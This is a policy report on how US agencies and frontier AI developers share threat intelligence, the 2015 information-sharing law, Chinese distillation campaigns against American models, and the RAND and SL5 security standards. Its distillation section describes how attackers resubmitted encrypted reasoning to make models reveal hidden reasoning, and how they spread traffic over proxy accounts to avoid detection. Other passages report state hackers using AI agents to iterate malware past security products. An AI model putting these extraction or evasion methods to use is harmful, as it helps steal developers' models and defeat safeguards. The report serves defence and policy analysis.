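The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA announced in 2021, brings agencies and companies together to plan and exchange information. CSET notes that the collaborative has held tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talk through an imaginary attack, and suggests giving it a larger role in sharing intelligence with frontier developers. *AI Security Priorities* also suggests building on it by adding agreed ways to strip out sensitive details and to act on urgent alerts.

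Exercises help with the delivery step because people who have rehearsed together know whom to call. But neither publication describes a case where the Collaborative's warning stopped an attack, or reports how quickly its warnings arrive. The Collaborative's design is reasonable for a relationship among a few companies and agencies, but there is little public evidence of its results.

The NSA's service to defence contractors makes more direct use of intelligence. The NSA established its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to draw on what the agency learns from foreign signals intelligence, and more than 1,000 industry partners had signed up by May 2024. The service is free to contractors that confirm they are eligible and sign an agreement. NSA (2024) describes services that include non-public threat intelligence that companies can discuss with the agency, automated penetration testing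 (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), and a search for weak points visible from the internet.

The most interesting of these services for AI developers is protective DNS. DNS translates a web address into the number of a machine, and the protective version blocks addresses on a list of malicious ones. The NSA can therefore protect a contractor from a malicious address without revealing how it found the address. In the invented case, the agency could have blocked the control server for an enrolled contractor by day 3, without first writing a warning that anyone at the company could read. The block might still alert the group, and it would not protect a technician who typed a password into a fake form on an unlisted site.

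In a pilot of protective DNS, the NSA and its partners examined more than 4 billion queries, identified over 3,500 malicious domains and blocked over 13 million suspicious connections, according to Security Magazine. They blocked about one query in 300. A single infected computer can try to connect thousands of times, so the number of attacks could be far smaller than 13 million.

Bailey Bickley, who leads the centre's work on defending contractors, told ClearanceJobs that the NSA has unique knowledge of foreign states' plans and capabilities but "rightly" does not see how those states target domestic company networks. The agency therefore needs companies to report what they find.

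A developer's eligibility for this service depends on its defence work, which is an odd way to decide who gets warnings about the theft of frontier models. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a wider role for the NSA's AI Security Center, which would work with CISA and the intelligence agencies to provide usable intelligence on insider threats, including unclassified accounts of how foreign states approach developers' staff. Such accounts would have helped the technicians in the invented case, and can describe a general method without revealing anyone's list of names.

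### Secrecy, clearances and equal treatment

Classification can prevent intelligence sharing even when everyone wants to share. The Commerce and Justice departments told inspectors that they had no workable way to move indicators from classified to unclassified systems. *Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that CISA and other agencies had planned to make the unclassified parts easier to extract. CSET suggests that when intelligence is too sensitive to release in any form, agencies share what they have learned from running secure facilities. Developers could use that advice, but they would not learn from it that an attack was coming.

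Another approach is to clear more people to receive secrets, a process that belongs with staff vetting. DHS had 1,991 active clearances for private-sector partners across every industry in 2024, and CISA officials considered that enough. The FBI authorised 12 for sharing cyber intelligence in 2023 and 19 in 2024, seven of which were still awaiting the result of a background investigation. The FBI can also give short-term access in some operations after an abbreviated investigation. There are few frontier developers, so a handful of cleared people at each might be enough if they had the authority to act. A cleared security chief can order a password reset without giving the reason, but can't easily ask 20 uncleared engineers to hunt for something they aren't allowed to know about.

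Government can make threat intelligence less generic by tailoring it to a sector, as the Treasury Department does for finance. An office there takes intelligence that matters to financial firms, has the department's own intelligence staff verify it, and rewrites it in unclassified form. In May 2024 the department added an automated feed tailored to financial institutions. This works because the office's staff understand both classified reporting and banking. *AI Security Priorities* warns that people with expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity are scarce, so an equivalent office for AI would be harder to staff.

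Officials may also worry about favouring one firm. A warning that reaches one developer a week before its rivals is valuable, and regular contact with an agency could become a selling point. A sensible rule could send victim notifications only to the victim, and accounts of attackers' methods to every frontier developer at the same time. Deciding who counts as a frontier developer is awkward, because a small group is easier to trust with sensitive material but leaves out smaller companies that may be closer to the frontier than officials realise.

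### Fewer people to pass on the warning

All of these remedies require staff. CISA lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The agency has since tried to rebuild, but the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut about $700 million and 900 jobs. IT Brew put CISA's funding at just under $2.4 billion for fiscal 2026, down from almost $2.9 billion the year before.

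In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, people from both parties and from industry said that CISA had become much weaker at coordinating with companies, and that some organisations now go to industry alliances or consultants instead. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was issuing fewer alerts. In September 2026, the agency dropped six free security assessments for infrastructure operators because of its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). According to Warner, the FBI has also reassigned cyber agents. He now buys more commercial intelligence but says that some of his old contacts are irreplaceable.

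In October 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA was not part of it. Experts Geller consulted for a follow-up article in November thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

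CISA's decline may affect a frontier developer less than it affects a water company, because the developer has its own security team and the best intelligence on hostile states comes from the NSA and the FBI. But a supplier such as a maintenance contractor with a small security staff is likely to rely on free public help. In the invented case, the attackers chose the contractor for its access to the developer.

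### The 2015 Act and its December deadline

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the legal protection for much of this exchange. Sharing under the Act is voluntary. Companies that follow its procedures are shielded from liability for monitoring their own systems for security purposes, and from antitrust liability for exchanging threat information with competitors, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and nobody can obtain the shared material through freedom of information laws. The Act also overrides conflicting state law, as Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. Companies must remove personal information that has no direct connection to the threat, and the government may use what it receives only for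 limited purposes.

These protections matter most in the later steps of the chain, when the developer searches its logs, reports its findings and perhaps alerts a rival that uses the same contractor. They cover "cyber threat indicators", which the Act defines broadly enough to include methods of defeating security controls, and "defensive measures" against a threat. But the threat has to act on or through an information system. A job offer with a malicious attachment easily meets that requirement, while a cash bribe to a technician meets it less clearly, at least until the technician uses a computer. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them, for instance to mention distillation attacks.

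The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but only through 11 December. Both MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, give that date. Its recent history has been untidy:

- The Act expired on 30 September 2025, during the run-up to a government shutdown.
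- Congress revived it on 12 November 2025, until 30 January 2026.
- It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February 2026. That extension ran to 30 September and applied retroactively to the original expiry date.
- A stopgap funding law then carried it to 11 December.

A longer extension has support in both parties. Section 1706 of the House-passed annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and require the government to maintain its ability to share indicators in real time. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants the renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Funding talks were deadlocked on 20 November (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a large package that could include government funding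 and the defence bill, but negotiations were continuing (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

Another lapse would probably not stop sharing. The one in autumn 2025 seems to have had a limited effect, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, and Daniel has not seen much change either. But he thinks the uncertainty has discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This is a bigger problem for AI than for banking, because frontier developers are still setting up arrangements that banks have had for years. The uncertainty could also affect the Treasury Department's Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. The administration considers Gold Eagle dependent on the Act, according to industry associations quoted in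 Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

Information shared before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expires stays protected afterwards. Agencies could still warn developers after that date, and CISA told DHS inspectors in 2025 that it had no near-term plan to close its Automated Indicator Sharing service even if the Act expired. Developers would have a harder decision about whether to reply, because their lawyers would have to approve each reply without the Act's protection.

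## Threat intelligence from developers, and the case of model distillation

Developers also have intelligence to share with the government. A developer knows who opened each account, how they paid, what they asked the model and which network they used, and it logs attempts to break into its systems. An intelligence agency would normally need legal process or an intercept to learn any of this.

### What developers see

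People who use a model to prepare an attack have to tell it their plans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, describes a hacking group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used AI to research targets, register web domains, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic found more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could see the list of targets and the tools being built, while a victim could at best see its own break-in.

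In November 2025, Anthropic reported a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used its model, Claude, to carry out attacks on about 30 targets with little human direction. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese group, banned the accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities. By September 2026, it was finding that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, worked the same way, so it no longer treats an operation's sophistication as a sign that a state is behind it.

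A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Account records can be misleading too. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a company's stolen API key to attack other organisations for about three weeks, so the account belonged to a victim.

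Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide what to tell officials and when. It also published lists of indicators. After uncovering a fraud built on fake dating apps, it gave Apple and Google the details relevant to their platforms and alerted the other AI companies whose models the fraudsters had used.

The report covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyber operations to distillation, but not break-ins at Anthropic itself. Companies have good reasons not to publicize break-ins, though another developer trying to protect its weights would probably learn more from one than from a case of fraud.

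### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes a distillation attack when a company trains on the output of another company's model at scale and without permission.

The simplest distillation method is to send the teacher many prompts, save its answers, and fine-tune the student to produce similar ones. Another is to have the teacher grade the student's answers, then use reinforcement learning to make highly graded answers more likely. Most measures that protect weights do not prevent distillation. RAND's cap on outgoing data, for example, is designed to let answers through.

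The most valuable output for distillation is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because a student model can learn the method from it as well as the result. Developers usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary. But the model may need it later in the conversation, so OpenAI sends the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with its next request. Anthropic sends a signature that its servers use to look up the reasoning.

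Attackers found that they could save one of these encrypted items, submit it in a new conversation and ask the model to write out its contents. They did not have to break the encryption, because the developer's own system decoded the text as designed. Independent researchers tested the weakness on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google systems in early July 2026 and could not reproduce it after the companies acknowledged their report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

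OpenAI saw an extraction campaign of this kind begin on 1 July and surge on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. It shut the campaign down by 28 July. Anthropic says two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, used the same method on Claude. Three rivals had the same vulnerability at the same time, so the first to notice it could usefully warn the others.

### The published figures

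Anthropic first quantified the problem in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The September report has much larger figures. The daily averages below are simple divisions and assume that "May to July" means all three months.

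| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

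The totals cover different periods, so they understate the size of DeepSeek's campaign relative to Alibaba's. They also mix several activities. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own, which is unauthorised resale as well as a way to gather training data. Z.AI used Claude mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Some requests failed. One company tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and Claude rejected the vast majority. The number of exchanges therefore measures traffic, and only loosely indicates how much the student model learned.

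The number of accounts matters as much as the number of exchanges. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through about 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, and no human customer behaves like that. In one ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Each of those accounts would look like a light user to a developer, so the campaign becomes visible only when someone connects the accounts through something they share.

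Anthropic's investigators made that connection using network addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed some of the findings. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because publishing the logs that would prove the case would also show future attackers what to hide. OpenAI has the same difficulty. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for the core of the July campaign without offering hard evidence.

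### From the April memorandum to the September warning

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used intermediaries to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memorandum to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memorandum committed the government to share intelligence on these campaigns with American AI companies and to explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, The Next Web reported. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable,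 Anthropic's top publicly available model, to build its own Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched rapidly between access methods to avoid detection. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) gives his account and Beijing's reply.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint cybersecurity advisory. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models that several of these companies had copied and the skills they were after. They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it had ordered them.

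### What the warning told developers

The advisory's main audience already knew much of what it said. In February, Anthropic had named three of the six companies and described the "transfer stations", proxy services that resell access to American models in countries where the developers do not offer it. The agencies may well have learned some of this from the developers.

The newer information was about activity across companies. Anthropic can count an attacker's requests to Claude, but it can't see what the same attacker sends to GPT or Gemini. The agencies described the activity against all these models in one document, and showed, for instance, that Moonshot had drawn on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

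The agencies also give details about the attackers' side of the connection, which a developer would find hard to learn from its own logs alone. They describe Chinese developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams, switching automatically to another route when one was blocked, and running quality checks to catch answers that an American company had deliberately spoiled. Knowing about the quality checks helps an engineer decide whether spoiling answers is worth the trouble. The agencies do not explain how they know these details.

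The government's list and Anthropic's September list also differ. Only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime, and only the agencies named StepFun, which they say copied four Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026. StepFun does not appear in Anthropic's account of campaigns since February, so either the government knew of a campaign that Anthropic had missed, or Anthropic knew and chose not to publish it. The agencies also repeat the accusation that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data for Kimi K3, but the only attempt on Fable that Anthropic recounts was by Z.AI, and the vast majority of the large batch of relayed requests it describes went to its Opus models.

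Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have had in mind DeepSeek's update to V3 later that year, but the dates as printed can't all be right. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, counts training on a permissively licensed open model as authorised distillation. The developers' own evidence still supports the advisory's general finding, but these problems weaken the model-by-model lists that made it distinctive.

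### What it asked them to do

The agencies asked developers to detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, alter answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another and with the cloud platforms and resellers that carry the traffic.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that include use at all hours without normal human variation, new subscriptions that immediately hit their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. Most of these signs would catch traffic like Alibaba's, but only coordination between accounts would help much in detecting accounts that make six requests a day.

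The request to alter answers is more contentious. A developer could show less of the reasoning, reach the same correct answer by varying routes, or send a suspected user to a weaker model without saying so. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to find out. If a developer had 10 million accounts and its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, 10,000 customers would be affected. Varying the reasoning while keeping the answer correct does them little harm, but secretly switching them to a weaker model is harder to defend, particularly if they use it for code or medical questions.

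Anthropic relies mainly on measures that a wrongly targeted customer would notice. It blocks requests, bans accounts and asks users it suspects to prove their identity. Stronger safeguards can also divert copying to other models, as Farrow and Szanton's model predicts. Z.AI's staff tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the protection on both to be weaker.

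### What only government could add

A developer can ban an account, but it has little power over a company in Beijing that opens another. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Governments can take action against the company behind the accounts.

First, the three agencies can add an attribution that carries weight abroad. When Anthropic accuses Moonshot, it is accusing a competitor. The agencies, which have foreign intelligence, are more credible, and only they are in a position to judge what Chinese officials knew. But they also have an interest in the matter, and they published their conclusions without the underlying evidence.

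Sanctions are the second. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act has been before the House since 15 April, and The Next Web wrote that the September advisory took the form such accusations take shortly before officials discuss sanctions. Sanctions would also hurt companies at home. In July, dozens of startups wrote to the administration to warn against strict curbs on foreign models, which many companies prefer because they are cheaper, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

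Diplomacy is the third, and it affects when the warnings appear. The April memorandum came three weeks before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi, and the September advisory came shortly before another. Officials may have wanted the subject discussed at the meetings, or at least stated publicly beforehand. An engineer at a developer would have preferred the advisory in July, when at least three of the campaigns in Anthropic's table were running. Public documents are a poor way to deliver urgent warnings, so the intelligence sharing promised in April will be most useful if it leads to private ones.

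### The replies, and how much copying yields

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state newspaper Global Times. Moonshot, which had denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation, declined to comment on the advisory.

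The charge of a double standard has some basis. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, as OpenAI has since pointed out (Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). But the comparison applies only to training, while Anthropic's complaint also covers stolen payment cards and login credentials, false identities, and the private conversations of Chinese companies' customers, which no common industry practice excuses.

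It is less clear how much the copying helped. The agencies say the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' work. The scale shows how much effort the companies put in, which suggests they expected to benefit, but it does not show how much of a finished model's ability came from Claude or GPT. After the July accusation, several researchers said they had seen no evidence for it, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The Frontier Model Forum notes that the result depends partly on how much computing power the copier has, so a company still needs chips and competent engineers.

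Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the attackers collected, including gains in dangerous skills that the exchanges barely covered. This is the most relevant evidence, but Anthropic gives no figures, and it also uses distillation to argue for export controls on chips. A convincing test would be to train the same student model with and without the copied data and publish the difference. Until someone does that, it seems reasonable to believe that distillation saved the Chinese developers time and money, but to doubt any estimate of how much.

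### Where rivals can compare notes

Spreading a campaign thinly across several companies works only if the companies do not compare records. American developers have one forum for comparing them, and two proposals would add others. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), and the national security specialist Rebecca Hersman argued for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" (Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*).

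| | Frontier Model Forum | AI-ISAC | AI Threat Fusion Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Operating | Proposed in July 2025 | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Who joins | Large AI developers | Critical-infrastructure companies and agencies, with the Department of Homeland Security in the lead | Frontier developers and national security agencies |
| What passes | Threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities | Threats to the security of AI systems | Classified intelligence one way, reports of suspicious users the other |
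| Who pays | Its members | Undecided; members' fees support most ISACs | Probably government, for the most part |
| Antitrust and liability | The 2015 Act, where it applies | The same | Would need new legal authority |
| Privacy | Members must remove irrelevant personal details to keep the Act's protection | The same | Hersman asks for strong civil liberties protections |

The Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share this kind of information. OpenAI gave the Forum its findings on the July campaign and also sent them through government channels. The Forum's advantages are that it already exists and that its members run the models under attack and can pass on details of a suspicious payment card without waiting for declassification. Its weakness is that much of the traffic runs through resellers and proxy services outside the Forum.

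Comparing customer records raises a privacy problem that is partly technical. Two companies can exchange scrambled versions of card numbers or email addresses, so that each learns only which ones they have in common. Simple scrambling does not protect card numbers, because a computer can try every possible number, but stronger methods exist.

The 2015 information-sharing law protects competitors who exchange cyber threat indicators, but it excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer's terms of service. Using fake identities and stolen cards goes well beyond such a violation, but signing up under a real name and then training a model on the answers may not. Antitrust lawyers would also worry more about rivals who agree on which customers to refuse than about rivals who share what they have seen and then decide separately.

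The government does not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC, almost 17 months after proposing it. It was also meant for companies across critical infrastructure that use AI, so it might not have suited developers worried about theft. Water utilities have a sector body, WaterISAC, that sends them warnings, but AI developers have no equivalent. WaterISAC posted the September advisory on the copying of AI models for its members two days after publication.

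Two other developments could help fill that gap. In July, CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework for councils of agencies and infrastructure operators, for an initial two years (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). An August proposal would designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, giving developers access to a range of federal services (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Both would rely on CISA's depleted staff.

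Hersman's centre would instead cover biological, chemical and nuclear threats. She argues that channels for sharing information about cyber threats are fairly well developed, while almost nothing comparable exists for these. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping a weapons programme needs to know what real programmes lack, which is highly classified. Agencies, in turn, need quick and suitably sanitised reports of users who ask worrying questions. Hersman wants a permanent body with secure computers and security-cleared staff from both government and developers. She suggests that it could grow out of a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships on threat intelligence, red-teaming, vetting and data-centre security.

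The argument for a classified centre is persuasive for weapons threats, because neither government nor developers can do the analysis alone. For distillation, such a centre would mostly slow the work down, because the useful facts are account records that were never secret, and the people who need them include fraud analysts and cloud company staff without clearances.

A two-way classified channel could also frighten customers. Anthropic's distillation report shows how much a developer can learn by accident. Moonshot's requests to Claude included surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military, and DeepSeek's exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. American intelligence officers would want such material, and a German engineering company might then wonder who reads its prompts. Clear public rules on what a developer may pass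 on, and at whose request, would protect both the developer's business and its customers' privacy.

### Reporting what a model can do

Developers also learn what their models can do before agencies do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for passing on this knowledge, loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws privately before publishing them.

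A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, discovers that a model can do something dangerous, for instance find and exploit flaws in power-grid software. The finder reports it to a government coordinator, who sorts the reports and forwards the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on the risk. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report, with named agencies in charge of each type of risk.

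Many of the experts interviewed thought that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Companies afraid of liability for staying silent might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while those unsure whether the law protected a report might send nothing.

Part of this system now exists for software flaws. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, collects flaws that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates and sends them to the people who can fix them. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and participation is voluntary. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies considering joining to look at how Gold Eagle will handle liability and confidentiality. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to name the participants at the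 launch.

Gold Eagle deals with individual software flaws that a model finds, which have a vendor and usually a patch. If a model can help design a pathogen, no vendor can issue a patch, and defenders might need years to develop a vaccine or better screening of DNA orders. Early reporting would be more valuable for biological threats than for software flaws, but the arrangements for it are less developed.

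## What technical security standards for frontier AI specify

A technical security standard is a written set of protective measures, precise enough to check whether a system has them. Unlike threat intelligence, it works without knowing about a particular attacker. In the invented case of the data-centre contractor, the warning arrived four days after the attack began. If a standard had already required maintenance staff to log in with a physical security key as well as a password, the stolen passwords would have been useless from the start, and no agency would have had to protect a source.

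*AI Security Priorities* uses the phrase "measurable security baselines". A developer can build to a baseline, and an inspector can check it, only if it specifies the numbers. Current standards for frontier AI omit several of the most important ones.

### From threat model to control to test

Most of this work builds on a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, contains more than a thousand security and privacy controls in 20 families, such as access control and personnel security. Federal agencies have to use it, and private organisations can choose to. A typical control is a short requirement with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve certain commands, and the organisation specifies which ones.

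A general catalogue fits no particular system exactly, so groups of users write overlays. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the writers of an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance and fill in the blanks. For a frontier developer worried about bribery, the path from threat to test might look like this:

1. Threat: a foreign intelligence service pays an engineer to copy the weights.
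2. Control: AC-3(2), approval by two people.
3. Value for the blank: every export of model weights.
4. Test: an engineer tries to export a dummy model alone, and the system has to refuse.

NIST's companion guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, offers three ways to check a control: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the mechanism. Documents would show that the company has a two-person rule for exports, but only attempting an export without a second person's approval would show whether the system enforces it.

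Researchers have written overlays of this kind for two of RAND's security levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to stop organised criminals and insiders. It covers 31 of the more feasible attack vectors, and RAND expects a developer to need six to 12 months to implement the controls. The overlay for the top level is much less complete, but it shows more clearly how far a frontier developer would have to depart from normal practice.

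### Who wrote the SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, produced the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Version 0.1, from March 2026, has six named authors. About 100 technical participants supported their work, including security engineers from frontier developers, data-centre companies and government security specialists. A separate group of executives advised on direction.

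The Task Force thanks the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and former security leaders from Google. It lists two people under government titles, and both have left those posts. Rob Joyce directed cybersecurity at the NSA, and Steven Hernandez held the top security job at the US Agency for International Development. The list was not final, and the Task Force also mentions unnamed government partners.

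The government's clearest contribution to the standards is their source material. The building rules come from the intelligence community's directive for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, the shielding specification from the NSA, and the supply-chain measures from NIST. The standards also mention some better options that a private company cannot ordinarily get, such as NSA-certified encryption devices and a programme of vetted chip factories.

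The draft has 43 controls, compared with RAND's 262 for a lower security level, because it is limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. Later versions are supposed to add most of what the Defense Department already requires for secret data in the cloud.

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate in *AI Security Priorities*, published four months later, that SL5 would take at least five years. Three people whom the Task Force thanks also co-wrote that agenda. The Task Force seems to have based its date on when it expects developers to need SL5, while the agenda's estimate seems to reflect how long the work will take.

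### What the draft would have a developer build

The threat model is RAND's highest class of attacker, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and years to work. RAND concentrated on copying, but the Task Force's draft also covers sabotage and disruption. It also extends protection to research software, data that could poison a model, and answers that a rival could use for distillation.

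The SL5 network is designed mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. The argument is that, at that point, a model earns more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. This assumption shapes the whole design. The network has no connection to any outside network, so a developer could not sell access over the internet to a model kept there. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* simplifies in a similar way by covering only data centres that one company owns and uses solely for training, because each further use multiplies the security problems.

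Within the isolated network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller networks with stricter rules. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Experiments that do not need direct access to the weights run in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network.

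The buildings follow the rules for government secure rooms. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, people enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. The racks that hold the weights also need metal shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power, because a nearby listener could otherwise reconstruct some of the data. A developer can equip a secure office in San Francisco and link it to a distant data centre through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. This partly answers an objection that Lisa Thiergart, the draft's first-listed author, raised in the 2025 talk *Security*, that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert.

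The accelerators have to protect the weights even from the server that houses the chips. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally and blocks the server from accessing the memory that holds it. Chips also encrypt the data they send each other. Current products fall short because memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a secure mode of the server's main processor, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attack. A developer has to raise such requirements with the chipmaker before the design is final, which is one reason to publish an early draft.

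Even a chip that runs only approved operations can leak if an attacker puts those operations in a harmful order. One suggested remedy is for the chip's built-in software to check the whole sequence, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Another is for the developer to bundle operations into larger programs and verify each bundle in advance.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels.

| Level | What the draft attaches to it |
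|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access; fresh background check every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Standard confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring, as at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custody of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving; fresh check every 13 months |

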